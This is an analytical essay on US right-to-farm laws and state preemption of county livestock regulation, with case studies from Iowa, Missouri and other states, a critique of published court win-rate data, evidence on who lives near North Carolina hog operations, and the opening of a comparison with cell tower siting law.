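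The county lost at every level. The state supreme court ruled in 1999 that hog facilities clearly count as animal husbandry and were therefore exempt from zoning, except for building and setback lines, according to a digest in the Environmental Law Reporter (1999). The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, because the exemption covered "animal and poultry husbandry" and set no limit on size. The county's argument was better suited to the legislature.

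Around the same time, Illinois legislators gave counties a formal but non-binding role in choosing sites for large livestock facilities. If a proposed facility would use a lagoon or hold more than 1,000 animal units (a measure for comparing species; 1,000 units equals 2,500 finishing hogs), the county board sends a recommendation to the state Department of Agriculture. Diamond and colleagues report that the department commonly overrides objections. By contrast, a company that wants to build a waste disposal site in Illinois needs local approval before it can apply for a state permit. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let counties zone confinements of more than 500 animal units, but as of 2022 they could not.

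Neighbors in Knox County went back to court in October 1999, when Roy and Dianne Kell sued The Highlands and its partner, Murphy Family Farms, alleging that the smell had made it impossible to enjoy their home. Two months later the Illinois attorney general also brought a case, according to a filing with the Illinois Pollution Control Board.

### Right-to-farm laws that override local rules

Many right-to-farm laws also restrict local governments directly. Diamond and colleagues count 31 state laws that override local rules generally and six that do so in agricultural zones. A Barn Raiser excerpt from the same researchers' 2023 book also gives 31, of which 18 had the provision from the start and 13 gained it later. It names only New York as limiting the override to agricultural zones, with no explanation for the other five.

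The 31 laws differ a good deal in strength. Arkansas and Colorado void local ordinances that make a protected farm a nuisance or order it to abate one. Idaho bars local governments from declaring a farm or its expansion a nuisance if it follows generally recognized practices. Under a narrow reading of clauses like these, a county could still require half a mile between a barn and a house, because it would not be declaring the barn a nuisance. Alaska's law is broader and supersedes any municipal rule "to the contrary".

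In 1999 Michigan legislators amended the state's right-to-farm law to override new local zoning ordinances. According to a timeline by the Sierra Club (2022), which campaigns against CAFOs, a man named Heinze bought 35 acres in 1997 to raise 6,000 to 7,000 hogs. In April 1998 Belvidere Township began requiring a special permit for CAFOs, and the dispute went to court. The appeals court held that the right-to-farm law, as it stood when the case began, was no defense against zoning. The Sierra Club finds the sequence "disturbing", but the timeline alone doesn't prove that the township's case caused the amendment.

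Pennsylvania went further in 2005 with Act 38. A farmer who believes that a local ordinance unlawfully restricts farming can ask the attorney general to review it, and the attorney general can sue the township. The farmer doesn't need to hire a lawyer, but a township that wants to keep its ordinance does, and a small township may repeal it to avoid the cost.

### Iowa's health ordinance and scoring system

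Iowa counties had a stronger legal position than most because voters added county home rule to the state constitution in 1978. Humboldt County used it to pass several livestock ordinances. One concerned agricultural drainage wells, which carry field water underground. Humboldt had 155 of the state's 300 or so. In 1997 a trial judge upheld all of the ordinances except the one on air quality. In March 1998 the Iowa Supreme Court struck down the ordinances as contrary to the state's uniform scheme, with two justices dissenting strongly, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

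Legislative leaders had already announced that they would end county regulation whatever the court did. The House passed its bill 59 to 40 that April. House members had wanted to stop counties from regulating farming in general, but the Senate would agree only to a ban on livestock rules. The resulting statute forbids county rules on "a condition or activity occurring on land used for" raising animals, unless state law expressly authorizes them.

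Worth County still tried to regulate confinements in 2001, when its health board, a citizens' committee and the supervisors produced a Rural Health and Family Farm Protection Ordinance. The ordinance limited how much hydrogen sulfide, ammonia and other gas a confinement could release, and gave violators ten business days to fix the problem. It also set air standards inside the buildings, required lung and tuberculosis tests for new workers, and made operators install wells to monitor groundwater. A month later the county Farm Bureau, a group called Friends of Agriculture and several residents sued.

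In *Worth County Friends of Agriculture v. Worth County* (2004), the county told the Iowa Supreme Court that its ordinance regulated health and affected livestock only indirectly. Justice Cady answered that the ordinance protected health only by controlling how operators handled manure, which is part of raising livestock. He praised the ordinance as thoughtful but held that the state statute "left no room for county regulation." The county also warned that this reading would void its ordinances on hazardous materials and water wells, but the court declined to consider them. The county could not rely on home rule either, because the 1978 amendment lets counties act only in ways "not inconsistent with the laws of the general assembly."

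Iowa counties do have a part in approving large new sites, through a scoring system called the master matrix. It applies only to roofed confinements that need a construction permit, generally those for at least 2,500 finishing hogs, according to a county association's webinar (ISAC 2016). A county that adopts the system each year can score applications, join the state's site visits, and recommend approval or denial (ECOS, *Iowa Livestock Master Matrix Adopted in 89 Counties*).

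The applicant earns points by choosing from a list of measures that go beyond the legal minimum, such as building farther from the nearest house. The *Master Matrix* (2024), a form from Iowa's Department of Natural Resources, sets the passing score at 440, half the available points. It also sets minimums of 53.38 for air, 67.75 for water and 101.13 for community impacts, each about a quarter of the points in its category.

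The county checks the applicant's arithmetic and evidence, but Iowa DNR guidance bars it from scoring arbitrarily. If the site complies with state law and has a passing score, the department must give preliminary approval even if the county objects. The county can then appeal to a state commission. A board that opposes a site because, for example, forty families live downwind has to find points that the applicant did not earn. A barn for 2,400 hogs generally avoids the scoring.

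### Wisconsin's state standards

Wisconsin let local governments keep requiring permits but took away most of their discretion. Under its livestock siting law, a town or county that requires a permit for a large livestock facility must approve any proposal that meets state standards, with narrow exceptions. In *Adams v. State Livestock Facilities Siting Review Board*, a 2012 opinion quoted by Diamond and colleagues, the state supreme court said the law also "expressly withdraws" the power to attach certain conditions to a permit. The Town of Magnolia had approved a dairy's expansion but added conditions to protect water. A state board removed or changed several of them, and the court sided with the board.

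Wisconsin's standards do at least cover odor, using a score that depends partly on how close the neighbors are. A state can therefore have a single set of rules and still regulate odor, which neighbors complain about most.

### Missouri's county health ordinances

In northern Missouri, Premium Standard Farms built 96 hog barns and 12 lagoons on 3,084 acres in Lincoln Township. The township's zoning rules required each lagoon to be at least a mile from any home and to carry a $750,000 bond against a spill or bankruptcy, a total of $9 million. The company refused to comply, the township sued, and in 1997 the Missouri Supreme Court ruled for the company. Barn Raiser attributes the result to the right-to-farm law. But in *Jeremy and Janice Borron v. Buck Farrenkopf* (1999), the Missouri Court of Appeals explained the ruling as an interpretation of the zoning statute, which did not allow townships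 to regulate farm structures.

Counties then turned to Section 192.300 of the state code, which lets them make rules that "tend to enhance the public health" and keep out disease. Linn County used it to require permits, cleanup bonds and minimum distances from homes and streams for large CAFOs. The Borrons, who wanted to keep about 18,000 finishing hogs and 2,750 sows on 1,120 acres there, challenged the ordinance, arguing that it was really a zoning rule.

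The Court of Appeals conceded that the rules had "a zoning quality about them" but upheld them in 1999. The judges found plenty of evidence linking hog waste to polluted groundwater and disease, and compared the ordinance to a county's limits on tobacco sales. They also rejected the claim that state law preempted the ordinance. They reasoned that the state's CAFO statute had a sentence preserving local controls, and that a county can add requirements to a state rule without conflicting with it, unless the county bans what the state allows.

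Farm groups thought the counties were cheating by using health ordinances. The Cattle Site's *Single set of rules required for Ag industry to operate* (2007) called the ordinances a clever way around the law requiring voters to approve county zoning. The ordinances did avoid a vote, but holding one would not have helped the counties, because the zoning that voters could approve did not cover livestock.

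More counties followed slowly. Sierra Club's *The Facts about CAFOs and Health Ordinances* (2013) counted twelve with health ordinances. KCUR's *Missouri Supreme Court upholds state law prohibiting local regulation of animal operations* (2023) reports that twenty counties had some kind of restriction by 2019, while Lewis & Clark Law School puts the number with health or zoning ordinances on animal feeding at 29. By either count, most of Missouri's 114 counties had no such restrictions.

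### The 2019 law and Cedar County's lawsuit

Missouri's legislature intervened with Senate Bill 391, which passed the Senate 23 to 11 and the House 103 to 44, according to LegiScan's *MO SB391* (2019). It barred counties from regulating farms with health rules "inconsistent with or more stringent than" state rules on health, the environment, and air and water pollution. In return, according to the official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *SS SB 391*, a company planning a CAFO had to notify property owners by certified mail within three times the state's minimum distance from homes, up from one and a half times. Anyone who took liquid manure from a CAFO had to spread it at least 50 feet from property lines.

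Cooper County's health board adopted Regulation 6 two weeks before the law took effect. The regulation limited hydrogen sulfide, ammonia and dust from CAFOs and restricted underground manure storage and manure spreading. Six days later, the board, Cedar County (which had a 2016 ordinance), and several neighbors and advocates sued to protect the regulation.

In 2021, while the case was still in the trial court, legislators tightened the wording so that county rules could not be "inconsistent with, in addition to, different from, or more stringent than" the state's. Show-Me Egg was planning a chicken farm in Cedar County at the time. According to KTTN's *While Cedar County, Missouri awaits ruling in CAFO lawsuit*, the company's lawyer wrote that June that the county's ordinance was unenforceable and that the company would seek damages if the county insisted on a health permit. A rural commission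 would have to take the threat seriously even if it expected to win.

The Missouri Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the counties in *Cedar County Commission v. Governor Michael Parson* (2023). Their main argument relied on the state's constitutional right to farm. Voters had made that right "subject to the duly authorized powers, if any, conferred by article VI", the article on local government, and the counties took this as protection for their authority over farms. Chief Justice Wilson pointed out that article VI lets counties manage their business only "as prescribed by law", and concluded that the legislature can widen or narrow those powers as it likes.

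The counties also argued that ordinances older than the amendments should remain in force. Wilson replied that the legislature had not acted retroactively, because the old ordinances became void on the day the 2021 wording took effect.

The argument about Regulation 6 was closer. The health board said its rules filled gaps, because the state had no standard for some of what they covered. An appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2001, when a statute forbade a state commission to adopt air rules "stricter than" federal ones and the court found that a rule could not be stricter than a federal rule that did not exist. Wilson answered that Missouri's statute also prohibited rules "in addition to" the state's, and a rule that fills a gap is an addition. Missouri can therefore stop a county from limiting ammonia even if the state has no limit of its own. The phrase "in addition to" came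 from the 2021 amendment, so the health board would have had a better case under the 2019 wording.

### What Missouri counties could still do

After the ruling, counties kept their general health power over everything except farms. Smaller counties with voter-approved zoning can still regulate farm buildings in flood hazard areas. They can presumably also adopt rules identical to the state's, though this would add little. Otherwise, they can write to the state about a permit, as anyone can.

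Some counties have instead sought certification as "agri-ready". Ashlen Busick of the Socially Responsible Agriculture Project, a group that helps residents oppose CAFOs, told IPM Newsroom for *Midwest states court indoor hog and poultry production* that the program was a way to deter counties from passing health ordinances. In 2025 a Missouri senator introduced *SB 400*, which would have deleted the restriction on farm rules. Neighbors can still sue for nuisance, but since 2011 they have been able to recover little beyond lost property value.

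### The right to farm in state constitutions

In 2012, North Dakota became the first state to put a right to farm in its constitution, after about two-thirds of voters approved it. Farm groups wanted such amendments partly because they feared ballot measures by animal welfare organizations. The North Dakota text guarantees "modern farming and ranching practices" and forbids any law that abridges the right to use agricultural technology and modern livestock production. Missouri voters approved their own amendment in August 2014 by about 2,400 votes out of nearly a million.

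Oklahoma's proposal, State Question 777, was the strongest. It would have barred the legislature from restricting agricultural technology or livestock methods without "a compelling state interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, which right-to-compute laws later adopted. Opponents said the measure would limit the state's ability to control water pollution, and about 60% of voters rejected it in November 2016. Texas voters approved a milder version by nearly four to one in November 2023. It protects "generally accepted" farming practices but lets the legislature authorize rules necessary to protect the public from imminent danger or to conserve natural resources.

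Courts have so far given Missouri's right-to-farm amendment little effect. In 2016 Eric Vimont, representing himself, argued that it protected him from a county rule on raw milk. The Missouri Court of Appeals ruled against him in *Eric Vimont v. Christian County Health Department*, noting the "scant case law" on the amendment and deliberately keeping its ruling narrow because lawyers had not briefed both sides. The next year the state supreme court held that the amendment did not cover growing marijuana. The amendment did not help the counties in *Cedar County* either. An ordinary statute ended county regulation of CAFOs, and a later legislature can repeal it by majority vote.

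### One set of rules, and what it leaves out

After the Worth County ruling, Chris Gruenhagen, a lawyer for the Iowa Farm Bureau, told Radio Iowa that it "restores certainty" for farmers, who would have only state and federal rules to follow. Missouri Farm Bureau's *Science-Based Animal Agriculture Regulations* also argues against "a patchwork of unscientific county rules". A company with growers in a dozen counties has good reason to want to avoid a dozen different ammonia limits, and few rural health boards employ an air quality engineer.

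The industry's argument about science has some support. Missouri's health department concluded in 2009 that odor might harm neighbors' quality of life but that local odor ordinances would not improve their health, according to the Socially Responsible Agriculture Project's *Guide to Confronting Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations in Missouri* (2020). This was a problem for counties whose only authority was over health. Counties usually protect residents' comfort through zoning, but the legislature had exempted livestock from it.

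Opponents reply that the state rules don't cover what neighbors care about. Missouri Coalition for the Environment's *Additional Concerns* calls air emissions from CAFOs virtually unregulated, because state permits mainly address water. Missouri's odor standard applies only to operations of at least 7,000 animal units, or 17,500 finishing hogs, and the state had about 19 of these in 2019. The Bohr Farms building that led to the *Labrayere* lawsuit, with about 4,000 hogs, is far below the threshold. More than 90% of Missouri's CAFOs operate under a general permit, and the most common kind requires notice to neighbors but no public comment period.

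Opponents slightly overstate their case on siting, since Missouri does require a minimum distance between animal operations and homes. The Sierra Club gave it in 2013 as 3,000 feet for the largest operations. But the required distance doesn't depend on how many homes are nearby or whether they are downwind, and counties could no longer require a greater one.

Uniform rules also depend on the state to write and enforce them. Until 2016, at least four of the seven members of Missouri's Clean Water Commission, which oversees CAFO permits, had to represent the public. The legislature then overrode a veto to let farming and mining interests fill up to six seats. In 2021, a worker at a Smithfield operation left a valve open and spilled an estimated 350,000 gallons of hog waste, polluting at least 12 miles of streams, KCUR reported. The fine was $18,000.

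## Who gained and who lost under right-to-farm laws

Legislators said right-to-farm laws would protect family farms. Loka Ashwood, a rural sociologist, and Danielle Diamond, a lawyer, have spent years with several colleagues checking that promise against the statutes and the court record. They found that large animal operations win their cases more often than any other kind of party, and that farmers who operate under their own names win least often. This pattern remains after some corrections, but court outcomes show only part of who gained from the laws.

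### Counting the court cases

The first study, *Property rights and rural justice* by Ashwood, Diamond and Walker (2019), dealt only with statutes. Two of them collected every state's law in the summer of 2016 and tagged its clauses by theme, working separately until their tags mostly matched. They found the word "production" in 90% of the states' definitions of farming and "farmer" in 12%. Only four states (Iowa, Maine, New Jersey and New York) supported their stated aim of saving farmland with a legal means of keeping it from urban uses.

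The team then searched the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis for court opinions that cited a right-to-farm law. In 2022 Diamond and colleagues reported 293 such cases. In 197 of them the law decided the outcome or bore on it, and all the win rates come from those 197. CAFOs were parties to 36, and business firms (corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies) to 92. A party that won on some points and lost on others counts as a winner.

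The 2022 figures are inconsistent. The text says CAFOs prevailed in 25 of their 36 cases, or 69%, but the table lists 34 wins, or 94%: 17 as defendant, 12 as plaintiff and 5 in part. For firms, the text gives 65% of 92 cases, or about 60 wins, but the table's columns add up to 65 wins, or 71%. The 65% may be the number of firms' wins, copied into the percentage column by mistake. Cases with a CAFO on each side could also inflate the table's totals, but it would take nine such cases to explain the difference between 25 and 34 wins.

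*Empty Fields, Empty Promises* (Ashwood, Imlay and colleagues, 2023) updated the data, and its figures are the ones to use because they add up. CAFOs won 17 cases as defendant and 4 as plaintiff, and split 4, which makes 25. Multiplying the book's percentages for each level of court by the number of cases at that level gives the same totals for CAFOs, firms and sole proprietors.

| Party | Cases | Won outright | Split ruling | Won at least in part |
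|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFO | 36 | 21 | 4 | 69% |
| Business firm | 92 | 52 | 10 | 67% |
| Government body | 97 | 56 | 7 | 65% |
| Resident | 59 | 24 | 8 | 54% |
| Landowner | 117 | 48 | 7 | 47% |
| Homeowner | 48 | 16 | 4 | 42% |
| Sole proprietor farmer | 41 | 15 | 2 | 41% |

The rows overlap, because a homeowner is also a landowner and 19 of the 25 winning CAFOs were also firms.

When the 2019 article came out, Diamond was also director of field operations at the Socially Responsible Agriculture Project, which helps residents oppose CAFOs, so she was not a neutral observer. Auburn University mentioned the role in its announcement. Harvard Law School's *New Study Shows How U.S. Farm Laws Advance Environmental Injustices* (2022) reported the team's call to repeal the laws altogether. But the team published enough detail for readers to check its calculations, and the five people who coded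 the cases for the book had a very high rate of agreement. The bigger problems are the limits of what a win rate can measure.

### What the win rates leave out

Counting split rulings as wins raises every group's win rate. Ashwood and colleagues treat the McKiver appeal, in which Murphy-Brown won only on punitive damages, as a split ruling, so it counts as a win for both the company and its neighbors. Without split rulings, the win rate falls to 58% for CAFOs, 57% for firms and 37% for sole proprietors, so large operations still win more often than small ones.

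The mix of cases is also odd. Governments were parties to about half of them, often in zoning disputes that had little to do with livestock farming. One case was about a fence in an Alaskan town, another about a junkyard in California, and a third about the size of a Massachusetts shop's electronic sign. The oldest case dates from 1971, before any state had a right-to-farm law, but the team kept it because it was about an agricultural nuisance.

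This matters for sole proprietors, who won at least in part in 41% of their cases. They sued in nine of those cases and lost all nine, including Eric Vimont's challenge to a county rule on raw milk, described earlier. Right-to-farm laws mainly protect farmers who are sued, so those nine losses are weak evidence of how well the laws work. In the remaining 32 cases, sole proprietors won at least in part 17 times, or 53%. The published tables don't allow the same correction for CAFOs, but it would probably change their rate less because they were usually defendants. Large operations still seem to do better, but by a smaller margin than 69% to 41%.

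In *Right-to-farm laws*, a generally admiring review of the book, Ebel (2026) points out that Indiana, where CAFOs and firms won most often, had only seven such rulings, and some states had only one.

The most serious limit is that published opinions exclude disputes that ended without one. The researchers left out settlements, which are usually private. Smithfield's settlement ended 26 suits by about 500 people, most of which never produced an appeals court opinion. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose, published opinions make them look more successful than they are.

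Neighbors can lose more under right-to-farm laws than win rates show, because win rates leave out suits that are never filed. Suppose 100 households near hog barns would sue under the common law, and 60 would win. The legislature then passes an immunity with an exception for negligence, and only ten households can find a lawyer who thinks they can prove it. Six of the ten win. The win rate is still 60%, but 54 households have lost an award they would have had.

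West Virginia's law lets neighbors sue only over a material violation of federal, state or local law, and only if most of the affected landowners join in. Ashwood and colleagues found no published case there and suspect that the law has stifled suits. They may be right, but a state with few large animal operations would also have few suits. Hines's account of Iowa is a better guide to what an immunity takes away because, unlike the national count, it shows how neighbors fared before the legislature intervened. Those who sued CAFOs over odor usually won something.

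### Farmers on both sides

The team's argument about family farms depends on which farms count as family farms. Diamond and colleagues cite USDA figures showing that 89% of family farms are sole proprietorships, and they take the frequent appearance of firms in court as a sign that the laws serve somebody else. But the Oberts, who had farmed in Gibson County since the 1830s, put their new dairy in a limited liability company, and so did the Himsel relatives who raised hogs for Co-Alliance. The table counts families like these as CAFOs and firms. It therefore shows that incorporated and large operations win more than unincorporated ones, but not how often families win.

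Firms are also less overrepresented in the cases than they seem. CAFOs or firms were parties to 51% of the cases. By the same USDA figures, sole proprietorships account for 59% of the value of farm production and all other farms for about 41%. Some of the firms in the cases were not farming, which explains part of the difference and is a better criticism of the laws than the one the team makes.

Courts have let companies use right-to-farm laws even when they don't resemble the farmer with a new subdivision across the road whom legislators described in 1979. In 1995 a Mississippi court let a paper mill use the right-to-farm defense against claims that it had discharged sludge containing dioxin, reasoning that products made from timber are a crop. More than 300 residents of Prattville, Alabama, lost a similar case against International Paper in 2017. In Pennsylvania, 34 property owners sued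 over fields where Synagro, a waste company, had spread 11,635 wet tons of treated sewage sludge in three years. They complained of a constant smell of rotting fish, burning eyes and nausea. The state's supreme court held in 2015 that spreading the sludge was a normal farming activity.

Some of the losers farmed for a living. In Wisconsin, a crop and cattle farmer named Zink claimed that the cranberry operation next door was flooding his pasture. He lost for lack of proof, and under the state's fee-shifting clause he owed his neighbor's costs, including $24,000 in attorney fees. He argued that legislators had written the clause for conflicts between farms and other land uses, but the court held that it covered any suit over a farming practice. The Parkers in Indiana and Paul Lewis in North Carolina lived on land their families had farmed for generations, and both lost to larger neighbors.

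Ashwood told Auburn University that the laws can also stop small farmers from suing when their cattle drink from a polluted pond. This varies by state, and North Carolina's original act and Indiana's courts did not bar all such claims.

Small farmers have won with these laws too. In New York, a neighbor sued farmers over the barking of the Great Pyrenees dogs that guarded their livestock. The farmers, backed by the state agriculture department, won in 2006 and kept the dogs. California's law did not protect poultry farmers with 80 acres and 60 roosters from an ordinance that allowed them fewer than four roosters, because the court did not consider them commercial farmers. Ebel warns readers of the book against sorting farms into good family farms and bad CAFOs. Small farms can be careless, and many families would like to build large barns.

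### Who lives near the hogs

The best evidence about the neighbors comes from North Carolina. In *Industrial Hog Operations in North Carolina Disproportionately Impact African-Americans* (2014), the epidemiologists Wing and Johnston matched state permit records for 2,055 hog operations with the 2010 census. For each census block, the smallest area for which the census publishes counts, they checked whether a hog operation lay within three miles of the center. They excluded the five largest cities, which have no industrial hog operations, and 19 western counties that neither have such operations nor border a county that does. About 6.5 million people lived in the remaining area.

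About 986,000 residents of the study area lived within three miles of an operation. They included 13.1% of non-Hispanic white residents and 19.9% of everyone else, whom Wing and Johnston call people of color, a ratio of 1.52. Wing and Johnston repeated the calculation for particular groups, and then for the whole state, including its cities and mountains.

| Group compared with non-Hispanic white residents | Ratio in the study area | Ratio in the whole state |
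|---|---|---|
| All people of color | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Black | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Hispanic | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| American Indian | 2.18 | 2.39 |

White North Carolinians are more likely than Black ones to live in very rural areas, where hog farms are, and this hides part of the racial disparity in who lives near them. In blocks where at least 80% of residents were people of color, the share of residents living near hogs was 2.14 times the share in blocks with no residents of color. Among blocks of similar population density, it was 3.30 times.

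Earthjustice (2014), an environmental law organization, used the report in a civil rights complaint arguing that the state's hog permits discriminated by race. The North Carolina Pork Council responded in its magazine, NC Pork Report, with *The Truth of the Matter* (2018). The article objected that Wing sat on the board of one of the groups behind the complaint and had not disclosed this in the report. It also called the study area custom-made and the three-mile radius arbitrary, though Wing himself had said that any distance would be arbitrary.

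The objection to the study area is weak, because the whole-state ratios, though lower, are still well above 1. The objection to the radius is stronger, since smell and flies are worst close to the barns. The council hired a consulting firm, Resolution Economics, which compared people living within a mile of a hog farm with people one to five or one to ten miles away. White residents made up a larger share of the nearer group, and the council concluded that there was no discrimination.

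Those comparisons answer different questions. The consultants asked whether farms within hog country sit closer to Black households than to white ones, and apparently they don't. Wing and Johnston asked whether Black North Carolinians are more likely than white ones to live in hog country at all. Many people in the consultants' outer rings also live near some other hog farm, since NC Pork Report itself notes that in a few counties every location is within three miles of one.

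The council's own figures suggest a racial gap within one mile of a hog farm. The population there is about 60% white and a little under 24% Black, compared with about 70% and 21% in Wing and Johnston's study area. By these figures, a Black resident of the study area is up to 1.3 times as likely as a white one to live that close.

Neither side's data show how the pattern arose. Companies may have chosen places where they expected little resistance, or land may have been cheap there. Wing and Johnston did not examine income, but earlier research by Wing and others found North Carolina's hog operations concentrated in poorer as well as less white communities. Ashwood and colleagues report a similar pattern in Mississippi, citing *Environmental Injustice and the Mississippi Hog Industry* (Wilson, Howell and colleagues, 2002). A right-to-farm law doesn't put the barns in these places, but it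 determines whether the people living there can do anything about them.

### Health and house values

Wing and Johnston summarize studies of North Carolinians living near hog operations. When levels of hydrogen sulfide, a gas from manure, were higher, people reported more stress, more irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and more trouble with ordinary activities, and their systolic blood pressure rose. In a sworn declaration, Wing described an earlier survey of three similar communities. Residents of the one within two miles of a hog CAFO reported more headaches, coughing, diarrhea and burning eyes than residents of the one with no livestock operations. People who resent a farm may notice and report more symptoms, so the blood pressure readings are better evidence than the survey.

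The largest study looked at asthma symptoms among more than 50,000 schoolchildren at more than 250 schools, according to the Exchange Project's *Confined Animal Feeding Operations (CAFOs)*. Wheezing was 23% more common where staff had noticed livestock odor inside the school at least twice a month. Children at schools within three miles of a hog operation also had more symptoms than children farther away. But the Pork Council's writers found that schools within two miles had less wheezing than those two to three miles out. If the hogs were the cause, the nearest schools should have had the most. Distance is a crude measure, because wind and farm size also matter, but this result still weakens the three-mile finding. It doesn't weaken the odor finding, which doesn't depend on distance.

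The council also reanalyzed a study in which 101 people living within a mile and a half of a hog farm rated the smell twice a day for two weeks. They reported no smell or a very faint one about 80% of the time, and a strong one only 2.3% of the time. The council finds this reassuring. But at those rates, the average participant rating the smell twice a day for a year would record a strong smell about 17 times and a faint to moderate one about 125 times. Some neighbors would not mind that, but the people who sue presumably live with more than the average.

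*Unequal Harms of Nearby Large Swine Farms*, in Public Health Post, reports that more recent research has linked hog operations in rural eastern North Carolina to gastrointestinal illness, with greater harm to Black and Native American communities. *New Research Vindicates Scientist Attacked by Pork Industry Over Environmental Racism Charges*, on the advocacy site Inequality.org, cites a National Academy of Sciences study that attributes 17,900 deaths a year to air pollution from American farming. That total covers agriculture nationwide, so it is of little use for estimating the risk of living beside one barn.

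Neighbors who sued in Iowa won awards of $50,000 and $62,500 for lost house value, and an expert in Indiana estimated that homes had lost half or more of their value. The typical loss is likely to be smaller, because these neighbors sued over bad damage and one side or the other paid the appraisers.

When a state law limits neighbors' damages to lost property value, the award depends on both the price of the house and how bad the smell is. If the same odor lowers the value of a $60,000 house and a $300,000 house by 20%, the first family can recover $12,000 and the second $60,000. Ashwood and colleagues make this point about West Virginia, which adopted such a limit in 2019. They add that companies may choose to build where compensation is lowest, but offer no evidence that any have done so.

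Poorer families could also lose the right to sue. Paul Lewis lived on land that county records listed as his mother's. Murphy-Brown's lawyers argued that an heir to her estate was not a "legal possessor" of the property, as North Carolina's 2018 act requires. The judge dismissed his suit on other grounds, leaving open whether such heirs can sue. A ruling against them would most threaten families who pass land down without formally transferring the title.

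### Farms and herds after the laws

The census of agriculture might show whether right-to-farm laws kept farmers in business. Ashwood and colleagues compiled the number of farms in each sector from 1978, the year they give for the first of these laws, to 2017.

| Sector | Farms in 1978 | Farms in 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogs | 512,292 | 66,439 | −87% |
| Dairy | 221,007 | 40,336 | −82% |
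| Wheat | 383,367 | 104,792 | −73% |
| Corn | 919,297 | 328,101 | −64% |
| Beef | 1,032,952 | 729,046 | −29% |
| Vegetables and melons | 72,869 | 75,320 | +3% |

They write that the relationship between the laws and farm loss "cannot be overstated," but this table overstates it. Wheat farmers rarely face suits over smell, yet almost three-quarters of the wheat farms disappeared. More than a third of the hog farms had gone by 1982, when most of the laws were new and protected little beyond established farms. Ebel, who also has a low opinion of the laws, says they are not the root cause of farm loss and describes a farm crisis in the 1970s and 1980s that closed almost a third of the country's farms. Legislators said they passed the laws to stop the decline in farms, and the table does show that the laws failed to do so.

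State figures are no clearer. Since 1982, Wisconsin has lost 30% of its farms and 23% of its farmland. West Virginia, whose law grants much broader immunity, has gained 19% in farms and lost nearly 2% of its farmland. Comparing two states can't prove what the laws did, but anyone who believes that stronger immunity drives out small farms or saves farmland has to explain cases like these.

Neither the articles nor the book estimates the laws' effect separately from other changes in farming. This should be possible, because states passed the laws over nearly two decades and amended them in different years. A researcher could compare hog numbers in counties on either side of Indiana's border before and after the 2005 amendment. Comparing national totals from before and after the laws can't isolate their effect, because every state ended up with a law and cheaper machinery reached all of them.

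In North Carolina, right-to-farm laws may have mattered less to the growth of the hog herds than either side assumes. Between 1982 and 2006 the state's hog population grew from about 2 million to 10 million, according to Wing and Johnston, while the number of farms fell sharply. Through most of that growth the state had only its 1979 act, which Judge Britt later interpreted as giving farms no protection against lawsuits from people who had lived there before the hogs. Companies built anyway, perhaps because few neighbors sued until 2013. The legislature's 1997 ban on new farms with lagoons seems to have limited growth more firmly. In 2014 the state's permits allowed about 9.5 million hogs.

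### What the defenders can claim

The Sierra Club, which opposes CAFOs, quotes the usual argument that the laws discourage neighbors from suing, help established farmers with good practices win in court, and warn newcomers what farming involves. NC Pork Report uses satellite images to show subdivisions, churches and a country club going up near hog farms after 1997, when the state stopped allowing new hog farms. The people who built those houses came to the nuisance, and the original 1979 rule treated them fairly. The new houses also suggest that many buyers find living near hogs tolerable.

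Nobody in this literature has counted groundless suits. Residents won at least something in 54% of the published cases in which they took part, despite the statutes, so most suits that reach a published opinion are not frivolous. Some weak claims surely never got that far, and farmers gained when they avoided paying a lawyer to defeat one. A rule that shifts fees only for frivolous suits would give farmers much of the same benefit without deterring people like the Zinks.

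Contract growers probably gained too. The laws make it easier to borrow for a barn, and NC Pork Report says that thousands of Black, white and Latino workers and growers depend on the industry. Ashwood and colleagues reply that contracts leave growers with few other buyers for their hogs, so the companies can keep most of any saving. Even if they are right, a grower with one customer and little bargaining power is still better off with a loan and a contract than with neither.

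Right-to-farm laws may benefit shoppers by keeping meat cheap. Kinlaw Farms held nearly 15,000 hogs, and if it filled its barns twice a year, it would raise about 300,000 hogs in a decade. The $750,000 that the jury awarded the ten neighbors as compensation would add $2.50 per hog, or less than two cents a pound on roughly 150 pounds of pork. The whole capped award of $3.25 million would add about seven cents a pound. More neighbors might have sued, and legal fees would add to the bill, but shoppers would still hardly notice the cost of compensating neighbors. The price of pork is therefore a weak reason to pay them nothing, though it is a fair argument for limiting punitive damages.

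## Cell towers, drilling and crypto mines: similar protections, 1996–2024

Phone companies, drillers and cryptocurrency miners have also asked lawmakers to protect them from neighbors who object to them. They worried more about local rules than about nuisance suits, so the laws they obtained look more like Iowa's and Missouri's limits on counties than like farm immunity. Phone companies got a federal rule that has lasted thirty years. Drillers won in Texas but lost in Pennsylvania. Arkansas protected crypto mines in April 2023 and withdrew most of that protection within thirteen months.

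### Cell towers

In the mid-1990s phone companies needed thousands of new antenna sites, and many towns were refusing or delaying them. The House of Representatives wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write a national siting policy. Congress instead left zoning with state and local governments and limited how they could use it. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, at 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), a local government

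- may not prohibit wireless service, or do anything that has the effect of prohibiting it,
- may not unreasonably favor one company over an equivalent competitor,
- must act on an application within a reasonable time,
- must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence in a written record, and
- may not regulate a tower because of its radio emissions if they meet federal limits.

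A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly.

Residents can still go to a hearing on a cell tower proposed near their homes, and the board can still refuse the site if the evidence shows that the tower would loom over the neighborhood. The board can't use residents' fear of cancer from the tower's radiation as a reason to refuse. Some judges also discount testimony about falling house prices when it is based on that fear.

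The FCC has done much of the tightening since 1996. In 2009 it defined a reasonable time as 90 days for an antenna on an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). In 2018 the agency said that a local rule amounts to a prohibition if it "materially inhibits" service. Several courts had required more, such as proof of a significant gap in coverage.

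A town that loses a lawsuit over a cell tower usually has to issue the permit but doesn't normally owe damages, because the Supreme Court ruled in *City of Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005) that companies could not use the general civil rights statute to get them. This makes refusing a permit much less risky for a small town. By contrast, an egg company threatened to seek damages from Cedar County, Missouri.

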